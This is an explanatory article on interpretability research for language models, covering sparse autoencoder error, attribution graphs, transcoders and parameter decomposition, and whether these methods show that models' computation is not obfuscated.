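Here E is an average over many tokens. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the autoencoder does no better than always outputting the average activations.

The other common measure tests how much the missing part matters to the model. Researchers replace x with x̂ while the model is running and see how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report the result as loss recovered:

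loss recovered = 1 − (L_reconstruction − L_normal) / (L_zero − L_normal)

L_zero is the loss with the activations set to zero. Zeroing them usually ruins the model's performance, so the measure can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activations zeroed and 2.2 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder recovers 98% of the loss, but the model's perplexity rises by 22%.

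Sparse autoencoders tested in 2024 left a lot unexplained. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) describes a test in which Gao and colleagues inserted an autoencoder with 16 million entries into GPT-4. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. For Claude 3 Sonnet, autoencoders of three sizes each explained at least 65% of the variance at a middle layer, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). The largest, with 34 million entries, had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all.

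More recent figures are better, although they come from smaller models and are not directly comparable. The autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) explained 85% of the variance at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 89% at layer 19, with about 160 active entries per token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used 64 active entries on a range of models and, after correcting for a distortion in the usual score, found 12% to 33% of the variance unexplained.

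### Patterns in the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what the error consists of. They ran two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 texts and passed about 247,000 sets of activations through publicly released autoencoders. Then they fitted a linear formula that predicts the error from the activations,

x − x̂ ≈ Bx + c,

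using 150,000 of the examples, and tested it on the rest.

The formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder, which Engels and colleagues summarise as about half. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that these figures are averages over the coordinates of x, so they are not exactly shares of the total error. A similar formula predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, and over 90% in many cases. Simpler predictors, such as which token the model was reading, did much worse except in the first few layers.

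Missing features would explain this pattern. If a dictionary has no entry for "this text is in French", its error on French text will include the French direction, at the same strength as in x. A linear function of x can recover that strength if other features do not overlap with it too much. If many such features are missing and their directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared length of the error is roughly a sum of contributions from the active ones, which a linear function can also predict.

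Larger autoencoders struggled with the same tokens in the same contexts as smaller ones. To predict a large autoencoder's squared error on each token, it was often enough to take a small autoencoder's error and multiply it by a fixed number. The average error fell slowly as dictionaries grew. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the curve

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317),

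where m is the number of entries. This gives 31% for 16,384 entries, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for about a million. If the curve held for ever, 18.6% would remain however large the dictionary became, but nobody has tested it far beyond the sizes used to fit it.

In the middle layers, almost all the improvement came from the part of the error that the linear formula could predict. With the number of active entries held fixed, the nonlinear remainder barely changed in size as dictionaries grew many times larger. It shrank a little at some other layers.

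### What the nonlinear remainder might be

The error that remains however large the dictionary gets looks more like hidden computation than anything else in these results, but it could have more ordinary explanations. Engels and colleagues model activations as a sparse sum of features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can capture. In this model, the error contains features missing from the dictionary, the dense part, and mistakes the autoencoder introduces, such as the halved strengths in the three-feature example.

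To find out where each ingredient ends up, they made artificial activations from an autoencoder's output, so that they knew the true features. They added noise either to the activations, to imitate a dense part, or to the reconstructions, to imitate mistakes. The nonlinear remainder correlated strongly with the noise in the reconstructions (0.90) and only weakly with the noise in the activations (0.14). This suggests that most of the remainder comes from the autoencoder's mistakes. However, the method did not work well on artificial activations built from random directions, so the conclusion depends on how closely the artificial data resembled real activations.

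Attempts to reduce the remainder were less conclusive. A more thorough search for the best code, using the same dictionary, lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Poor encoding therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the dictionary itself may be at fault. The outputs of autoencoders trained on earlier parts of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of the remainder. A new autoencoder trained on the remainder left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. The difference is real but small, so even the remainder has some structure that a sparse dictionary can use.

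When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back into the model, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The nonlinear remainder therefore affects the model's predictions, but apparently only in proportion to its size.

A dense part could also encode something simple. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a model that tracks a character count by moving its activations along a curve. A dictionary of straight directions needs many entries to approximate a curve, even one with a simple meaning. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues that the review cites, doubling the dictionary cut the reducible part of the error by about 16% on GPT-2's activations, but by less than 3% on Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions.

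Training autoencoders on a single subject helps to separate missing features from other sources of error. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, mostly from exams. These medical autoencoders explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose ones. They had entries for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, while a general-purpose autoencoder covered the same texts with entries for words such as "often" and "used". The medical autoencoders also left a smaller error, which was harder to predict with a linear formula.

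This would be expected if much of the linear error comes from features that a general dictionary is too small to include. The comparison favours the medical autoencoders, though, because exam questions in a uniform format are easier to reconstruct than text of all kinds. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature a subject requires, but that claim is hard to accept as it stands because nonlinear error remained in their own experiments.

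The unreconstructed remainder could still contain something important despite its modest size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a language model's representations of concepts into two parts. One part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the other, much larger part did so in 5%.

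### Good reconstructions from the wrong directions

An autoencoder with a low error may still not have found the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose features they knew. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each example by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. In the more realistic version of the test, some features were active in about one example in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. They trained four designs of autoencoder, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and about 20 active at a time, so that the entries could in principle match the features one for one.

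All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with a dictionary entry is above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This helps to explain the high share of variance explained, because the most common 7% of features in such a distribution account for about half of all feature activations.

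Even when every feature was equally common, one design explained 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting, so the activations contained enough information to find the features, and the other designs missed them because of their search methods.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked these tests by giving them autoencoders that were partly random. In some, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In others, they fixed the encoder's weights, or allowed each direction to move only a limited distance from its random starting point. These are the results for one design on Gemma 2 2B:

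| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Recognising a concept from one entry | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The recognition test measures whether a single entry can reveal, for example, that a review is positive, and guessing would score about 0.5. In the editing test, researchers change entries to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. In the interpretability test, one language model describes an entry from examples of text that activate it, and another uses the description to guess which new texts will activate it. The best partly random autoencoder scored 0.87 on this test, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one.

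These results are stronger evidence against the tests than against sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues compare full training with whichever random version did best on each test, and no single version matched full training on all of them. The strongest version is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to the starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could move a direction much closer to a feature while the direction still counted as close to random.

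Full training gave the highest explained variance in every comparison, and on other data the gap between trained and random directions is far wider. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to Tessera, a model that summarises satellite observations as lists of numbers. With 16 active entries, trained autoencoders left 8.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 47% when the directions were random. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a test by Makelov and colleagues in which researchers had to control one behaviour of the language model GPT-2 by changing only a few entries. Random directions did much worse on that test too.

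### Autoencoders for untrained networks

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the autoencoder. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with Gaussian noise. They matched the mean and variance of each matrix, so a histogram of the weights would have looked much the same. Such a model has learned nothing and cannot predict text.

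Autoencoders trained on the random models still learned entries that another language model could describe. For the largest Pythia, the interpretability scores of these entries overlapped with those for the trained model. In smaller models, the trained version scored higher by a clearer margin. The scores fell to nearly chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues kept the trained model's weights but replaced each token's representation with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

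The likely reason is that text itself has sparse structure. Any given word is rare, and layers with random weights preserve enough information about it for an autoencoder to find. The entries from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and they did not become more abstract in deeper layers as entries from trained models did. Heap and colleagues conclude that an average interpretability score can't show that autoencoders learn anything from trained models, but they don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing.

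Board games allow a stricter test because the list of moves determines the true position. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which dictionaries trained on a chess-playing transformer scored 0.85 for reconstructing the board, while those trained on a random transformer scored 0.01. A linear formula fitted directly to each property of the board scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed some of what the network represented. At an early layer the dictionaries scored 0.52, but this fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces still on their starting squares.

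### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different dictionaries. If they found the network's true features, the dictionaries should be the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 entries on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The dictionaries shared just 30% of their entries.

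A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction quality stabilizes with much less training data than its dictionary does. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B came close to the reference in loss recovered, but only 2% of its dictionary entries strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Many quite different dictionaries can therefore give low error.

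These differences follow a pattern. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Most entries reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between. Removing the stable entries harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which mainly responded to punctuation and fragments of words.

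The unstable entries also occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. Similarly, two people can describe a plane with different pairs of axes and agree about every point in it. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same effect in artificial data, where autoencoders recovered the region containing the true features but not the individual features. In such cases the choice of dictionary is arbitrary, but nothing in the network is hidden, because a description of the whole region would be the same each time.

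### One direction that dominates the score

Some of the instability has an even simpler cause. Language models produce a few enormous activations, often at the first token of a text, and in the middle layers this can put 70% to 99.9% of all the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan showed that this distorts explained variance. If w is that direction's share of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

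unexplained share of everything else ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w).

One set of sparse autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance by the usual measure. They left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, about 890 times the reported error.

The same direction produces entries that seem important but differ from one training run to the next. An autoencoder can reconstruct the direction with one entry that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel each other out in other directions. TopK does not favor the single entry, so each run produces a different group. In the affected models, deleting one entry in the group does great damage because the others no longer cancel, much as deleting h₃ did in the disguised AND gate. On average, 47 of the 50 entries whose deletion did the most damage had no counterpart in another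 run, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan corrected this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 entries that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction fell by a third in Qwen 2.5 7B but by less than 5% in the other models they tested, so most of this error has another cause. Engels and colleagues had left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which removes the problem in only some models.

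### Telling hidden computation from a poor tool

A sparse autoencoder could have no reconstruction error on a network that runs an obfuscated program. For example, a network could run an obfuscated Boolean circuit that carries 1,000 bits from layer to layer. Its builder could store the bits in groups of eight, using 256 neurons for each group and switching on only the one that matches the group's current pattern. Each layer would then have 32,000 neurons, with exactly 125 active at a time. A dictionary with one entry per neuron would explain 100% of the variance and recover 100% of the loss, but it would not help anyone understand the program, because the entries would stand for patterns of scrambled bits.

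A simple network can also have a large reconstruction error. Suppose a network receives the temperatures at 1,000 weather stations, copies them from layer to layer and outputs their average. One sentence explains everything this network does, but if the temperatures vary independently, no dictionary with 64 active entries can reconstruct them well.

Low error therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has recovered a network's structure, and high error doesn't indicate obfuscation. Better evidence of recovery would be entries that match intermediate quantities researchers can check independently, as in the chess experiment, and that change the network's behaviour as predicted. The same entries, or at least the same small region of the activation space, should appear in new runs but not in a randomised network.

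To test whether reconstruction error is evidence of obfuscation, researchers would need to compare networks whose status is known. They could take tasks that short programs can solve, train some networks on them in the ordinary way, and build others from obfuscated code, perhaps using local mixing because cryptographic constructions are far too large. Both kinds should be similar in size and accuracy. If some property of the error reliably separated the two, researchers could look for it in language models. The error would also have to affect the behaviour in question and persist when researchers changed the training text, allowed curved or dense components, and used other decomposition methods.

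Larger or more specialised dictionaries reduce the linear half of the error, so it already does badly by this standard. The nonlinear remainder in the middle layers would be the better candidate for such an experiment.

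## How much of a language model's computation has been accounted for

Even a perfect sparse autoencoder would only list the features that are active at one point in a model. It would not explain how the model computes those features or what it does with them next, which is what an obfuscated program hides. Since 2025, researchers have tried to explain these steps mainly by replacing parts of the model with a more readable substitute and studying that, or by decomposing the weights themselves.

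### Swapping layers for transcoders

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing the input. Only a few of its features are active for each token, and researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

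In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an average of 88 active features per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an error of about 21.7% and an average of 235 active features per token.

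A tougher test is to run the model with every MLP replaced at once, so that errors in earlier layers affect later ones. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude the obvious ones, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The replacement also kept the original attention layers, so even full agreement would have left those layers unexplained.

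### Attribution graphs

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's. They fix the attention patterns (which tokens each attention head reads from) and some rescaling factors at their values in the original model. With these changes, the output matches the original model's exactly. The error terms would produce this match even if the transcoder had learned nothing, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is any good.

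With attention fixed, the features influence one another linearly. If feature s has activation a_s and the connection from s to t has weight w, then s contributes a_s · w to the input of t. The input of t is the sum of these contributions. An attribution graph shows them as arrows between the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so researchers delete the least influential parts and group similar features by hand.

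The simplest example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues checked this by changing the features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so it is the kind of intermediate quantity that should be hard to find in an obfuscated program.

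Addition is another example, and it can be compared with the small networks that learned modular addition. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths, then combines them. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, without changing the tens digit. They report that they mislabelled several features when they had only example texts to go by. For example, one that responds to adding a 6 and a 9 looked like a feature for sums that end in 5. They could correct such mistakes by testing all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, but features such as those involved in refusing a request can't be tested exhaustively.

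### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even in these cases, what they found covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal and depends on which prompts they chose.

Some failures come from the error terms, which a graph can't trace back any further because nothing feeds into them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in erratic capitals and scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, nearly all the nodes on its words were error terms, so they could not find out what had triggered the refusal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that deleting the error terms in a related method, which builds graphs from sparse autoencoders, severely disrupts the model.

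Other failures occur because the graphs show only active features, while an answer may depend on a feature staying off. For example, Haiku seems to decline questions about people by default, unless features for familiar names suppress that response.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error term. Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, while that feature gets 75% of its input from the words of the prompt and 25% from another error term. The replacement score is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score is more lenient, because it averages the explained shares at individual nodes instead of multiplying them along each path. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph built from cross-layer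 transcoders scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while a graph for the same prompt built from ordinary transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78.

Neither score measures mechanistic faithfulness, which is how well an explanation describes the computation the network performs. A substitute could give the right outputs through a different computation. Cross-layer transcoders make this more likely because they shorten chains of steps. On one prompt, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version omitted these interactions.

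Ameisen and colleagues tested the substitute's faithfulness by making the same change in the original model and in the substitute with its error terms included. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The two models diverged more with each further layer. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but did slightly worse on this test.

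### Explaining attention

Fixing the attention patterns makes some graphs useless. For example, Haiku answers B when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The original graph shows only that the model outputs "B" because it attended to the B in the question. It doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. Before a final rescaling, an attention head's score for reading from position k while processing position q is

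score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k,

where x_q and x_k are the activations at the two positions and W_QK is a matrix of weights. If a sparse autoencoder rewrites both sets of activations as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features plus some error terms. In the history question, the relevant heads respond to a "correct answer" feature on the words of option B. Kamath and colleagues could change the model's choice by suppressing this feature there and adding it to another option.

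The method explains why an attention head's score for one position is high, but it doesn't automatically explain why its scores for the other positions are low. It also uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the influences through MLPs are no longer linear and may be valid only for the prompt being studied.

As of 2026, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which readable substitutes from the OpenMOSS group replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for inspecting what an attention head does across a large body of text. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares a new type of cross-layer transcoder with ordinary ones on 100 prompts, with 360 active features per token in both cases. The average replacement scores were 0.617 for the new type and 0.577 for the ordinary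 ones, and the completeness scores were 0.902 and 0.894.

### Taking the weights apart

A transcoder is a different machine from the MLP it replaces, which is why its faithfulness is always in doubt. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid the substitute by splitting each weight matrix into simple parts that add up to the original:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

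Each part is a rank-one matrix, like the pattern hidden in noise in the earlier example. Its output lies along one direction, u, and depends only on the input's component along another direction, v. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. Unlike singular directions, these directions can overlap, and a matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the parts can match features in superposition.

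A matrix can be split into parts in infinitely many ways, and Bushnaq and colleagues look for a split in which the model needs only a few parts at a time. A second network learns to give each part an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. Training penalises high values of g. It also penalises parts that are important on many tokens, which discourages merging two unrelated jobs into one part. To check the importances, the method runs the model with each part multiplied by some number m between g and 1. A part with g = 1 therefore stays on, while a part with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. The model's predictions should barely change, whichever values of m are used.

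Deleting all the supposedly unneeded parts together would be a weaker test, because two parts might cancel each other out. In the disguised AND gate, deleting both h₁ and h₃ changes nothing, but deleting h₃ alone ruins the output, so the stricter test counts both as needed.

It also rules out a simple way to cheat. One could invent a separate part for each training text, tuned to reproduce the model's output on that text alone, and call all the other parts unneeded for that text. With the others off, the outputs would match the model's perfectly, although the parts would have nothing to do with how the model works. Turning some of the others partly on would ruin the match.

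There are far too many combinations to try them all, so training samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for others that do as much damage as possible. Bushnaq and colleagues call this method adversarial parameter decomposition.

### Results for a 67-million-parameter model

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text. The method could split the model's 24 weight matrices into as many as 38,912 parts, but only 9,972 were ever noticeably important. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972 parts (2.1%) for each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with various parts removed. The last column gives the share of the original training run that the unmodified model had completed when it had the same loss.

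| Parts left in the model | Loss | Increase in perplexity | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | none | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 1% | 82.4% |
| Needed parts, with the others reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 14% | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 26% | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 36% | 8.0% |

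On the last measure, the sparse autoencoder inserted into GPT-4 scored about 10%, and it replaced only one layer. A similar figure for all the layers of a model looks better, but that model is tiny and the two figures may not be directly comparable.

The results were much worse in the adversarial test, where an optimiser chose which supposedly unneeded parts to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation (very roughly a doubling of perplexity), 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. A model that guessed evenly among all 50,277 tokens would score at most 10.8, so some combinations of the removed parts are vital.

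They don't think a decomposition should survive every attack, because an optimiser can add up tiny random interference from thousands of inactive parts until it swamps the signal. But they suspect much more robustness is possible, and they don't know how much is enough.

Another result suggests that the parts are more than an arbitrary description. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), whereas transcoders kept using more features as their dictionaries grew. The parts were also about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders when an independent language model judged them by trying to spot which of several texts did not belong with the others.

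The parts give a short description of what the model does with one token, but not of the whole model. Each part contains 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so the 205 parts for a token contain at most about 800,000 numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they come from. All 9,972 parts together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the full list is not much shorter than the weights and may be longer. The list is progress towards a shorter account only if many parts follow common patterns that can be stated briefly.

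### A pronoun and a closing bracket

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that would keep this probability high with everything else switched off. They found a set of six, which raises the probability to 0.895. The six parts form two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other detects from the verb "lost" that a pronoun may follow.

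The six parts are an incomplete explanation because they fail the adversarial test. When an optimiser chooses how much of the other parts to leave in, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. The six parts promote "her" but do not hold back the computations that favour other words. A set chosen to withstand this test has 150 parts, and even then the probability drops to 0.443. For "The prince lost", the corresponding set has 160 parts, 95 of which are also in the 150-part set. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the main paths through these sets and did not try to explain the rest.

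In the other case study, the model is given "< u , v" and predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. The robust set has 158 parts. In the second attention layer, general-purpose parts carry information about the open bracket forward from earlier tokens. This helps to trigger a more specific search in the third layer for an earlier opening delimiter. Two MLP parts then raise the probability of the angled bracket. Deleting both from the original model lowers that probability to 0.046, and much of the lost probability moves to other closing symbols, possibly because the model still represents that a delimiter is open but no longer which kind. A few of the attention parts have no clear interpretation.

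Switching off most of a network before testing one of its parts can hide that part's importance. In the bracket example, deleting the second attention layer's output parts from the original model cuts the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so they clearly matter. But if everything outside the robust set is already off, the same deletion leaves the probability at almost 1. Many published searches for network circuits switch off everything outside the circuit in this way, and Bushnaq and colleagues think these searches are likely to underestimate how much of the network is involved.

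### An edit by hand

Someone who understands a part of a model should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part in the third layer that becomes active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly ever on other colons. When they redirected its output towards the letter "o", the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

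Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard way of retraining a small part of a model. LoRA made the change with fewer side effects than the hand edit when trained on 947 examples. With only ten examples, it had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. They chose this example because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons, and they call it cherry-picked for that reason.

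The main limit of the researchers' graphs is that they show how strongly one part of the model influences another on a particular prompt, but not the rule that connects them. Nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph without running the model. To fill this gap, the researchers would have to describe how the parts interact inside each MLP's neurons, where one part's effect depends on which others are active. They have only preliminary results on this.

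### A larger model, one matrix at a time

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai reported in *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) that adversarial parameter decomposition works badly on larger models. They used it to split one attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, into parts. A judge then saw four texts on which one part was active and one text on which a different part was active, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

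Their own method ties each part to a feature in the residual stream, making the part active exactly when the feature is. It also trains the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, whereas the earlier method relies on the model's final predictions, many layers away. The judge succeeded 57% of the time with this method. Removing the parts linked to a chosen feature changed that feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as much as removing random parts did, compared with 0.9 times for the earlier method. A transcoder adapted to the same task did slightly better with the judge (60%) but worse on removal (2.5 times).

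Working at this larger scale meant accepting a weaker guarantee. Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, because it gave mixed or negative results in their tests. The method also used 36,864 parts for a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, one of roughly 250 matrices in the model. Only 32 of these parts are active on a typical token, but writing them all down would take 18 times as many numbers as the matrix contains.

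Cao and colleagues also tried their method on the best-known circuit in a language model, which lets GPT-2 small, released in 2019, complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to several groups of attention heads. Some detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from his name, and a third group copies the remaining name. Cao and colleagues split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small without using any information about this circuit, and recovered parts that play these roles. In one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, removing a single pair of parts largely stopped it from doing so. These results agree with the 2022 outline, but they also show that whole heads are too coarse a unit, and several of the finer parts remain only partly understood.

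### Models trained to be readable

Researchers can also change how a model is trained rather than how it is analyzed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models that OpenAI researchers trained with most weights forced to zero. The researchers pruned these models and ordinary ones with a similar loss to find the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. Deleting one of these circuits severely damaged the model's performance on the corresponding task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

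According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

A sparse model, which has few non-zero weights, predicts text less well than an ordinary model of the same dimensions, so it has to be larger to reach the same loss. The figure of 16 compares models with equal losses, so it does not reflect a difference in how well they predict text.

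These experiments show that readable solutions to some language tasks exist and that gradient descent can find them when training requires them, but not that ordinary models contain the same solutions in a tangled form. The OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, using linear maps called bridges to translate between their activations. If mixtures of layers from both models predict text well, the two models presumably represent similar information at each layer, but they could still compute it differently.

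### Shares of what?

The published figures for how much of a language model researchers have explained measure different things, so there is no single overall figure.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Next tokens on which a substitute agrees | 50%, 18-layer model | Easy tokens, tokens the original got wrong, and attention |
| Prompts with a satisfying graph | About 25%, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Most of the mechanisms involved in each prompt |
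| Influence traced back to the prompt | 61%, one example graph | Whether anyone understands the features |
| Training needed for an equal loss | 12%, 67-million-parameter model | Rare behaviours and the worst combinations of removals |

Averages over tokens mostly reflect common and easy predictions. A model that had lost all its knowledge of chemistry would still do well on most text. Loss has the same weakness, and it also looks better or worse depending on whether it is compared with the loss of a ruined model or of an earlier stage of training. A count of parameters depends on which ones are included. Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose the table that links tokens to activations, which holds about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters. Counting prompts requires a representative collection, and there is no agreement on one.

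The numerators are also flawed, because most of these measures count what a substitute can reproduce rather than what people understand. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph that uses all of a model's own neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph has no error terms because nothing has been replaced, but it also explains nothing. A score of 0.6 therefore means little without some measure of how readable the features are and how many of them the graph needs.

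### Is the remainder shrinking?

Researchers have accounted for more of language models' computation since March 2025. Attribution graphs then left attention patterns unexplained, but by July researchers could explain some of them. Parameter decomposition had worked mainly on toy models until April 2026, when researchers used it to decompose every layer of a small language model. By September, a related method had produced readable parts from a model more than a hundred times larger. Neuronpedia reports that groups at several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. We would expect little of this progress if language models were obfuscated throughout.

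It is harder to judge how fast the unexplained part is shrinking, because researchers keep changing the model, the prompts and the measure. Where they have held these fixed, the gains from more effort are modest. The new transcoders of November 2026 raised the replacement score by 0.04 over ordinary ones. Ameisen and colleagues did find large returns from adding features, but the returns diminished as they added more.

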